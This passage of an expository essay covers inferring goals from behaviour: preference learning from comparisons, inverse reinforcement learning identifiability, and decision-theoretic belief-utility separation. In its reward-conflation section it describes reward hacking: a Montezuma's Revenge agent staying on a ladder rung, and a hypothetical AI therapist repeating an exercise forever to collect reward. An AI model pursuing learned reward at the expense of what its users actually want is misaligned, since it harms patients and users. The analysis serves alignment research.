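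Changing the estimated desires had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's preferences with those typical of another activity, the predicted probability that the pedestrian would go to that activity's places rose by about 14 to 34 percentage points. One reason for the difference is that pedestrians believed at most 5 of the 24 places were closed, so the network had few false beliefs to learn from. Another is that the belief edit kept the observed path, which already led towards the place now marked as closed. The drop caused by the belief edit held up for new pedestrians when the researchers allowed for repeated trips by the same pedestrian, but became borderline for familiar ones. A version of the network without belief estimates predicted destinations about as accurately as the full one, so an observer can predict where someone will go quite well while knowing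 little about the beliefs behind the trip.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers of AI systems often ask people what they want instead of watching them. They show a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and then have a program look for a reward function that would explain the answers. To do this the program needs a model of how people choose. The usual one gives each clip a score and makes the person more likely to choose the clip with the higher score:

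P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three ways to calculate the score. A clip consists of states s_0 to s_T and the actions a_0 to a_(T−1) taken between them, and r is the person's reward function:

Partial return: Σ r(s_t, a_t)

Cumulative advantage: Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]

Bootstrapped return: Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

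The partial return adds up the rewards in the clip and ignores whatever might happen next. The cumulative advantage compares each action with the best one available by adding up Q − V over the clip, where Q is the value of taking the action and V is the value of the state if the agent acts as well as possible. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(s_T), the person's own estimate, which can be wrong, of what will follow from the last state.

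Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that should quickly reach a treasure in a grid. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to the edge of the grid. Clip B shows it taking two steps. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, and a person who chose by partial return would prefer A. But most people would think about where the robot ends up. Someone who believes the left edge is a dead end will prefer B. Someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right beside the treasure, will prefer A.

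Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and B leaves the robot three steps away from it. B's bootstrapped return is then −2 + (10 − 3) = 5. A person who expects the grid to wrap around thinks A leaves the robot one step away, and scores A at −1 + (10 − 1) = 8. A person who doesn't expect this thinks A leaves it six steps away, and scores A at −1 + (10 − 6) = 3. The first person therefore chooses A and the second chooses B, although they want the same thing.

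Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, and a program with a correct model of the grid observes the first person choosing A. If the program uses cumulative advantage, it assumes that the person also knows how the grid works, so it takes going left to be a good move and infers a reward at the left edge. If it uses the bootstrapped return, it can attribute the choice to a high V at the left edge and correctly place the reward at the treasure.

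The program can separate r from V by having the person choose between two clips that end in the same state. V(s_T) is then the same for both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. An observer who only watches Dan can't set up this comparison.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if two axioms hold. Both axioms concern a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over endless futures.

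The reward representation axiom requires that some reward function expresses these preferences, so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward in the long run. The alignment axiom connects clips to lotteries. It requires that the person has some picture of how the agent will act and how the world will respond. If both clips continue according to this picture, the person must prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they prefer the future that begins with A to the future that begins with B. In this picture, the starting state must also make no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

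According to the theorem, if the axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V expresses the person's preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return, and in any such pair, r also expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. This is true even if the person's picture of the future is wrong, because the errors end up in V, apart from a constant that they may add to r. That constant is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't change which lottery the person prefers.

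Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The program recovered the same reward function from either person's choices between clips. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the grid has only 25 squares. Learning slowed when the researchers made the value estimates larger relative to the rewards, and sped up when all the clips ended in the same state.

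The bootstrapped model also works if people choose by partial return, because partial return is the case where V is zero everywhere. If they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about how the world works, none of the three models is sure to recover what they want.

The theorem also depends on what the clips contain, since r can assign reward only to the states and actions they describe. To find out whether Alice likes vegetables for their own sake, the program would need clips that include her later health, or at least describe each final state in enough detail for the program to hold her expected health fixed. If the clips showed only her dinner, the program could count the health she expects from vegetables as part of their reward.

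### When a means counts slightly as an end

Programs that use the partial return have no value term V for a person's expectations, so they treat those expectations as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove this for comparisons between single steps that start from the same state. Both steps have the same starting-state reward, so the person's choice depends only on the value of the state each step leads to. With enough such comparisons, the program learns a reward function that equals the person's value function, apart from a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

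Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which this leads to the worst possible result, even though rewarding an agent for a useful step gives it more reason to take that step. The states are the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, with rewards of 0, −1 and M, where M is large. The agent can choose to move or to stay. If it chooses to move in the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

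Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It collects 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, the best possible average. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there collects −1 per step, the worst.

Suppose the program gets every reward right except the instrumental goal's, which it estimates as 1 instead of −1. By its estimates, an agent that always moves collects 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.206 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 1 per step. The program will therefore choose to stay, and the person will get −1 per step indefinitely. If the other rewards are correct, any estimate above about 0.198 for the instrumental goal causes this.

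To measure how far a learned reward function confuses reward with value, Marklund and colleagues write it as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of conflation and is unrelated to the β in the planning model. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. The values are close because the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal on the next step. At β = 0.05, the learned reward for the instrumental goal is about −0.02, and the agent still does best to keep moving. At β = 0.1, it is about 0.96, and the agent does best to stay. The best choice switches at a β of about 0.061, so a learned reward function that is 94 percent reward and 6 percent value is at the threshold for producing the worst policy.

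The learned reward function encodes the person's belief about what comes next as a fixed reward, so it would still reward the instrumental goal even if the person came to believe that goal led straight back to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the example is so sensitive because the agent can't return often to the high-reward state and can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. They point to the same pattern in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained on a reward function learned from people climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Reaching the key would have ended the game, while the agent could keep earning learned reward on the top rung.

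They also imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. An AI trained on therapists' choices might learn to reward the short periods themselves. Since a cured patient no longer comes to therapy, the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

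Marklund and colleagues' proof covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learned reward functions to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value. Not every reward for progress causes this problem. If a program learned the exact advantage of each action and used that as the reward, the best policy would stay the same, because waiting at the instrumental goal would count as a poor move every time. But they cite tests in which agents did poorly when the learned advantages were only approximate.

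## What choices alone leave undetermined

The observer who saw Dan walk to the left cupboard couldn't tell whether he wanted tea or coffee, because the observer didn't know which drink Dan expected to find there. An observer who can also see how much people will pay for things learns more, but still can't separate what they want from what they believe.

Suppose Eva will pay at most $2 for an umbrella. She has no use for it unless it rains, so it is worth p × u to her, where p is the probability she gives to rain and u is what the umbrella is worth to her in dollars if it rains. From her price, we can infer only that p × u = 2. She may think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet, or think rain is quite likely but mind it less.

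| Eva's belief (p) | Umbrella in the rain (u) | Price now | Price if p becomes 0.8 | Price if p doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10 | $2 | $8 | $4 |
| 0.5 | $4 | $2 | $3.20 | $4 |

If a forecast convinces Eva that the chance of rain is 80 percent, her new price shows which row is correct. But if the forecast convinces her only that rain is twice as likely as she had thought, she will pay $4 whichever row is correct. So a belief intervention reveals u only if the researcher knows what Eva believes afterwards, or at least how many percentage points her belief moved.

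A researcher who only wants to know whether Eva likes umbrellas for their own sake doesn't need to know p or u, only that p has doubled. If carrying an umbrella is worth w to her in any weather, her price is w + p × u, and doubling p doubles only the second term. So if her price rises from $2 to $4, w is zero, and if it rises only to $3, w is $1.

### Ramsey's coin and Savage's bets

*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls Eva's case the problem of "the simultaneous determination of belief and desire". The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a solution in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one that the person doesn't care about in itself. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is such a proposition.

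Suppose Eva prefers a concert to a film. Somebody offers her the concert on heads and the film on tails, or the film on heads and the concert on tails, and she doesn't mind which. Let b be her degree of belief in heads, and let c and f be her utilities for the concert and the film. Her indifference means that:

b × c + (1 − b) × f = b × f + (1 − b) × c

This simplifies to (2b − 1) × (c − f) = 0. Since Eva prefers the concert, c − f is not zero, so b must be 1/2. This determines her belief even if no one knows how much more she likes the concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives this derivation in general form.

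The coin can then be used to measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between a dinner and a coin toss between the concert and the film, the dinner's utility is halfway between the utilities of the concert and the film. More comparisons of this kind fill in a utility scale, which can be used to measure her other beliefs. If she would swap a certain outcome for a gamble on some event, the utilities of the prizes show how likely she must think the event is.

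Eva's confidence that it will rain is harder to measure than her confidence that a coin will land heads, because rain affects what the prizes are worth. To use an umbrella as a prize, the researcher would need to place "an umbrella in the rain" on Eva's scale. That would mean offering it as the outcome of a coin toss, and nobody can make it rain whenever the coin lands heads. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) proposes a version of Ramsey's theory that doesn't rely on ethically neutral propositions.

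In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage took a different approach, describing a choice as an act that yields some consequence in each possible state of the world and laying down postulates for a person's preferences among acts. If the preferences satisfy the postulates and each consequence has the same utility in every state (state-independent utility), then one probability function and one utility function, apart from its zero point and unit, represent the preferences. If a dollar is worth as much to Eva in the rain as in the sun, a researcher can offer her small bets on rain, work out p from the bets, and divide the price of the umbrella by p to find u.

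Without this assumption the bets fix neither belief nor utility. Let P(s) be Eva's probability for state s and U(x, s) the utility of consequence x in that state. Her choices depend only on the products P(s) × U(x, s), added up over the states. Take any other belief P′ that gives every state some probability, and define a new utility function:

U′(x, s) = U(x, s) × P(s) / P′(s)

Then P′(s) × U′(x, s) equals P(s) × U(x, s) in every state, so the new pair predicts exactly the same choices.

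### Mr Smith and his wife's operation

The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection in a letter to Savage. His example was a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) makes the man, Mr Smith, a surgeon, so that his wife has good reason to want his opinion of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out what he thinks.

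Suppose Mr Smith gives the operation a 50 percent chance of success. If his wife lives, x dollars will have utility x to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious about money, and x dollars will have utility √x. The theorist lets him bet either on her death or on an event that he thinks has a 10 percent chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on the 10 percent event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of $9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He bets on the less likely event when the prize is $100 but switches to the more likely one when it is $9. Savage's fourth postulate rules out such a reversal, so the theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

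Baccelli also imagines that Mr Smith would give up all worldly concerns if his wife died. Money would then have negative utility for him, so he would rather have a prize depend on an impossible event than on her death. Another of Savage's postulates rules out this case.

But state-dependent utility doesn't always violate the postulates. Suppose Mr Smith gives his wife an even chance of survival, and money would be worth half as much to him after her death. A dollar paid only if she lives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a dollar paid only if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He bets exactly like a man who values money equally in both states and gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. His choices satisfy Savage's postulates, so the theorist attributes the two-thirds belief to him, though he doesn't hold it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes the general point that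 choices can show whether some state-independent utility function fits them, but not whether it is the person's actual utility function.

Savage conceded in his reply to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes the letter and reports an early view among theorists that there is no problem, because every pair of belief and utility that fits the choices predicts the same choices among acts. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a belief for other reasons. For example, an investor asks an expert about house prices to decide what to buy, not to predict what the expert will buy.

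The early view also has a more direct weakness when it is used to tell ends from means. The two descriptions of Eva predict the same behavior as long as she keeps her present belief about rain, but different behavior once somebody sets that belief to 0.8. A researcher who plans to change her beliefs must either know which description is right or use the change to find out.

### Getting at the belief another way

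Edi Karni and David Schmeidler looked for a theory that allows any relation between a person's preferences in different states. Their 1980 paper, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derived both probability and utility without Savage's restriction. A 2016 note with the same title adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome. For Eva, one prize could be "rain and an umbrella" and another "rain and no umbrella". The theory requires that her preferences among these lotteries agree with her ordinary choices within each state.

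The lotteries' stated probabilities have the same role as the forecast that sets Eva's belief to 0.8. If she says how she would choose given an 80 percent chance of rain, the researcher learns u, and her actual price then gives p. But she only has to imagine the 80 percent chance, whereas after a belief intervention she really expects it. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), a related system by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind doesn't guarantee a unique belief because it starts from an arbitrary auxiliary probability, while Karni and Schmeidler's own axioms guarantee one.

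Baccelli argues that any complete solution must rely on preferences that go beyond choices, since nobody can choose whether it rains. Tsakas tries to stay closer to ordinary betting. He describes a wife whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She values money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is.

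Suppose the wife knows that her husband has a 50 percent chance of receiving a promising drug in a trial and will otherwise receive a placebo. In Tsakas's method, the researcher asks her to bet on whether he got the placebo, rather than on whether he recovers. She bets first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether he took the drug or the placebo, and her bets reveal her beliefs.

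In an example with invented numbers, her bets show that she would think the placebo 20 percent likely if he recovered and 60 percent likely if he didn't. Let m be her probability of recovery with the placebo and n her probability with the drug. Since the two treatments are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

m / (m + n) = 0.2

(1 − m) / (2 − m − n) = 0.6

The solution is m = 0.1 and n = 0.4. The placebo has no effect, so the wife's original belief about his recovery must also be 10 percent. The researcher can then use the wife's ordinary choices to work out how much money is worth to her in each state.

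Instead of using a drug trial, the researcher could tell the wife that a doctor predicts recovery but has a 50 percent chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. For Eva, the researcher could use a weather app that may be broken. The researcher still has to assume that she doesn't care about the app in itself, and no choice she makes can test this. But Tsakas points out that a researcher can pick the app or the doctor after seeing what the person cares about, whereas Savage's method requires assuming that the person is indifferent to the event in question.

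### Asking people what they expect

Economists who study real decisions have usually dealt with the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that this assumption is often extremely implausible. A student deciding whether to go to college has to estimate how much a degree will add to her earnings, and even labour economists disagree about the answer. A wrong assumption can also hide a motive. If students ignore their own ability when they form expectations, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

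Manski also uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer who expects the responder to reject low offers may also offer half.

He imagines six kinds of proposer. Some want only to maximize their own share, and others want to maximize the product of the two shares, which is a strong form of fairness. Each has one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The table gives their best offers out of $12.

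| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $6, slowly at first | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer $6, an even split. An observer who sees that offer can't tell a selfish proposer from a fair one, even knowing that the proposer holds the second belief, because both kinds then offer $6. A belief intervention would separate them. If all six became certain that the responder would accept any offer, the selfish ones would offer nothing and the fair ones would still offer $6.

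Manski proposes asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people how likely they think they are to lose their jobs, become victims of crime or earn a given income. In the New York University study of college majors, researchers combined such questions with an intervention on students' beliefs, so they knew how far each student's belief had moved. The approach depends on people being able to report their beliefs accurately.

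### Many rewards fit one policy

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour over many steps. They usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent also has a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now.

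*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists some simple reasons why behaviour can't determine the reward. If every action has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change what the agent does. Even apart from these cases, two quite different reward functions may make the same policy optimal.

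Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much one policy leaves open. They assume an entropy-regularized agent, which gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. It takes every action with some probability and better actions more often, much like the planner in the previous section. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and λ is the weight on variety, then:

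λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q and V are the values of the action and the state, including the bonus. The observer can see the left-hand side. But Q(s, a) is the reward r(s, a) plus γ times the value expected from the next state, so the reward is:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that any function V can go into this formula. Each choice of V gives a different reward function, and all of them produce the policy the observer saw. In a grid with 25 squares and 4 possible moves, the reward function has 100 entries. The policy gives only 75 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the 4 moves in each square must add up to 1. The remaining 25 are the values of the squares, which the observer can't see.

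The observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the later rewards it leads to. Cao and colleagues call this the main challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Potential shaping

One way of disguising a reward function works in every environment. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward function:

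R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γ Φ(s′) when it arrives in a state and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, these cancel, so the terms add up to −Φ(s_0) over a whole history, where s_0 is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so it ranks its possible futures as before. The potential of any final state must be zero, because the agent never leaves that state and so nothing would cancel the bonus for arriving.

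For example, suppose a hotel guest spends the evening in the pool or the lounge and then has a good or a bad night. The reward is 10 for a good night and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 for the pool and 0 for everything else.

| Evening and night | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Discounted total for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, good night | 0, then 10 | 9, then 0 | 9 |
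| Pool, bad night | 0, then 0 | 9, then −10 | 0 |
| Lounge, good night | 0, then 10 | 0, then 10 | 9 |
| Lounge, bad night | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

A guest with the shaped rewards gets 9 for entering the pool, loses the 9 after a bad night, and gets nothing more after a good one. The reward for entering might make this guest seem to love swimming, but the two guests will make the same choice if they have the same beliefs about how swimming affects sleep.

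*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits Andrew Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process. Changing the transition probabilities, or the agent's beliefs about them, therefore can't reveal such shaping. This does limited damage, because the two guests also agree about which complete evenings are better. If both believe that swimming does nothing for sleep, neither will pay to swim. But a researcher who has inferred a reward function can't conclude from the reward of 9 at the pool that the guest values swimming for its own sake.

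The disguise works only for the discount rate used to build it. A guest with the same shaped rewards but a discount rate of 0.5 values the pool followed by a bad night at 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the lounge followed by a bad night at 0. So this guest would swim even if swimming had no effect on sleep.

It also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Suppose the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, so that the 10 for a good night comes during the night. The shaped function now gives 9 for setting off to the pool and −10 for leaving it. If the guest comes to believe that the pool is closed half the time, and that a closed pool means an evening in the lounge, setting off still gives 9, but the guest expects to lose the 10 only half the time. After discounting, this is a net gain of 9 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 that the original rewards don't offer, so the two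 guests can now choose differently.

### What a second environment adds

If the reward depends only on states and actions, observing behavior in two environments can be enough to determine it. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward function but have different transition probabilities or discount rates. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward that includes that agent's unknown value function, V. Because the reward is the same, the observer can set the two formulas equal and solve for both value functions.

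This works if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". Take two functions w_1 and w_2 that assign a number to each state, and suppose that for every state s and action a:

w_1(s) − γ_1 Σ T_1(s′ | s, a) w_1(s′) = w_2(s) − γ_2 Σ T_2(s′ | s, a) w_2(s′)

The pair is value-distinguishing if this can hold only when w_1 or w_2 is the same for every state. Cao and colleagues prove that if some reward function then fits both policies, the two policies determine it up to an added constant. The constant changes every reward by the same amount and never affects what the agent does.

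*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, let T_1a and T_2a be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Placing I − γ_1 T_1a and I − γ_2 T_2a side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all the actions, gives a matrix with 2n columns, where n is the number of states. The policies fix the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1.

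If the agents differ only in their discount rates, the condition is simpler. The researcher subtracts each other action's transition table from the first action's and stacks the differences. The resulting matrix must have rank n − 1, so the actions have to differ enough in where they lead. The hotel guests show why discounting can help. If a guest discounts the coming night by γ, a swim is worth w_M + γ × d × w_E. Ben would pay $7 if he cared fully about the night and $4.50 if he cared half as much. He would also pay $4.50 if he cared fully but believed that swimming helped half as much.

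Rolland and colleagues also identify a case in which no number of environments is enough to determine an agent's reward. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Eva may love or hate sunshine, but she can't change the weather, so a reward that depends only on the weather never affects her choices. The observer can't recover that reward from her behaviour in any climate. In principle, a belief intervention could reveal more than a real change to the environment, because somebody could convince Eva that she can control the weather and see which weather she picks.

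The theorems assume that each agent knows how its environment works, but the equations use only the transition probabilities the agent plans with. A researcher can therefore get a second set of equations by changing the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, without building a second environment. But Cao and colleagues' observer learns the transition probabilities by watching what happens after each action. This fails after a belief intervention, because the real transitions haven't changed. As with Eva's umbrella, the researcher has to find out in some other way what the agent now believes. Small errors can also matter, since a slight change in a matrix's entries can change its rank.

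### When the reward depends on what happens next

Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state, so choices leave much more about the reward undetermined. For example, a guest who goes to bed after a swim might have a 50 percent chance of a good night. A reward of 10 for a good night and 0 for a bad one averages 5, the same as a reward of 5 for either. As long as the chance stays at 50 percent, the guest will behave the same under both reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same.

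They prove that if an agent makes the kind of random errors described in the previous section, its policy determines its reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. A perfectly optimal policy leaves more undetermined, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much.

S′-redistribution can make valuing something as a means indistinguishable from valuing it as an end. A guest whose reward is 10 after a good night and 0 after a bad one cares about sleep, while a guest whose reward is 5 either way likes going to bed after a swim. If both come to believe that the chance of a good night is only 25 percent, the first guest's average reward falls to 2.5 and the second's stays at 5. Changing beliefs can therefore separate reward functions that differ by S′-redistribution, but not those that differ only by potential shaping.

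Without such a change, someone who observes an agent in one environment can infer almost nothing about what it would do in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever a state and action have different transition probabilities in two environments, a reward function that fits the behaviour in the first can give that state and action any average reward in the second. For example, a reward of −185 for a good night and 195 for a bad one averages 5 when the chance of a good night is 50 percent, but 100 when it is 25 percent.

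Comparisons between clips of behaviour can reveal more about rewards than policies can. Skalse and colleagues find that if people compare clips of any length and their errors follow a particular formula, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. If they also consider what they expect to happen afterwards, as in the bootstrapped return, their comparisons again depend on their beliefs.

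### Separating goals from the way an agent plans

So far the observer has known how the agent plans, apart from some random error. But an observer may not know what systematic mistakes the agent makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such an observer can't distinguish these mistakes from the agent's goals using behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

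An agent can be modeled as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and confusion. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one can define a planner that produces π from any reward function. An assistant trying to serve the agent therefore can't rule out any reward function from the policy alone.

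Scientists usually respond to this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the agent has no goals and its planner just outputs π. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the agent is punished for following π and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

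These pairs are simple because a program can build them from π with a few extra lines. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler. A sensible account of a human is probably longer, since it would also have to specify each bias. For instance, people's bids for goods can depend on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the account would have to include how strongly, for which goods and for which people. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples rather than a proof. They also find that measures of simplicity that count running time don't solve the problem either.

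Even a sensible account of a policy has another of about the same length that fits equally well. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the policy, so do the reward function −R and a planner that does the reverse of p. The observer then can't tell an agent that competently pursues what it wants from one that competently pursues the opposite of what it wants.

Belief interventions can't distinguish this reversed agent from the original. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected R will make the same choice as one that has the same beliefs and picks the action with the lowest expected −R, whatever those beliefs are. The health-minded Alice assigned vegetables an expected utility of 8 and ice cream 7. Her reversed double assigns them −8 and −7 and chooses the lower number, so it also eats vegetables. If an article convinces both that the chance of good health is 50 percent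 with either food, Alice's expected utilities become 5 and 7, her double's become −5 and −7, and both switch to ice cream.

A change of belief does exclude some of the other explanations.

| Explanation of why Alice eats vegetables | After the article | If Alice switches to ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to be healthy and plans well | Switches | Still possible |
| She wants the opposite and always picks what she wants least | Switches | Still possible |
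| She eats vegetables by routine, whatever she believes | Keeps eating vegetables | Ruled out |
| She follows a list that prescribes a food for each belief | Switches | Still possible |

The list in the last row is the planner without goals again, but its situations now include beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows for this, because a state in their model can include the agent's whole history. Having read an article about vegetables is then one more situation, and the policy already specifies what Alice does in it. So no experiment on her beliefs can refute the general argument. Such an experiment can rule out a routine that ignores beliefs, but if Alice keeps eating vegetables, it can't distinguish that routine from a love of vegetables.

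To infer more about Alice's goals, the researcher has to assume something about her that her behaviour can't prove. One assumption is that she uses her beliefs to get what she wants rather than to avoid it, which excludes the reversed agent. Another is that her rewards depend on what happens to her and not on what she believes. This excludes an Alice who values eating vegetables for its own sake while she thinks they are healthy, and eating ice cream for its own sake once she no longer thinks so. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they think people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They point to a promising method, which starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the agent's systematic errors.

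A researcher could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and calls her opponent's bet. He can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the four tens. If she were a computer program, a researcher could read whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether it calls when its chances are good or bad. The researcher would still have to know that the program's variables mean what their names suggest.

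Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could watch what a human player does when she knows her opponent's hand. If she knows he can't beat her, she appears to want the money if she calls and to want him to have it if she folds. They add that we already make many assumptions when we read people this way, including that a player who calls when she knows she will win is trying to win.

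## A causal test for what an agent values for its own sake

In the poker example, the player's choice depends on the consequences she expects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of dependence to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

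Kenton and colleagues use this definition to design a series of experiments that identify an agent's decisions and separate the outcomes it values for their own sake from those it values only for what they lead to.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

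The graph runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse goes right, it can find the cheese by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

Chance of cheese if it goes right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Chance of cheese if it goes left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The arrows show that the mouse's position depends on its choice, but they don't show how icy the floor is. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the original variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable is p for the mouse's position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's policy for its choice.

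Researchers who study causes often assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. For example, altitude affects air temperature the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. An agent's policy is an exception because it can change in response to other mechanisms. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so the mouse starts going left. If q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so it does best to set off left in order to end up on the right. The graph therefore needs arrows from p and q to the policy.

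In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). The mouse changes direction only when this number changes sign, so a small change in the world may not change its behavior. If q falls only to 0.6, the mouse still finds the cheese 55 percent of the time by going right, so its policy stays the same.

### What the mouse has to know

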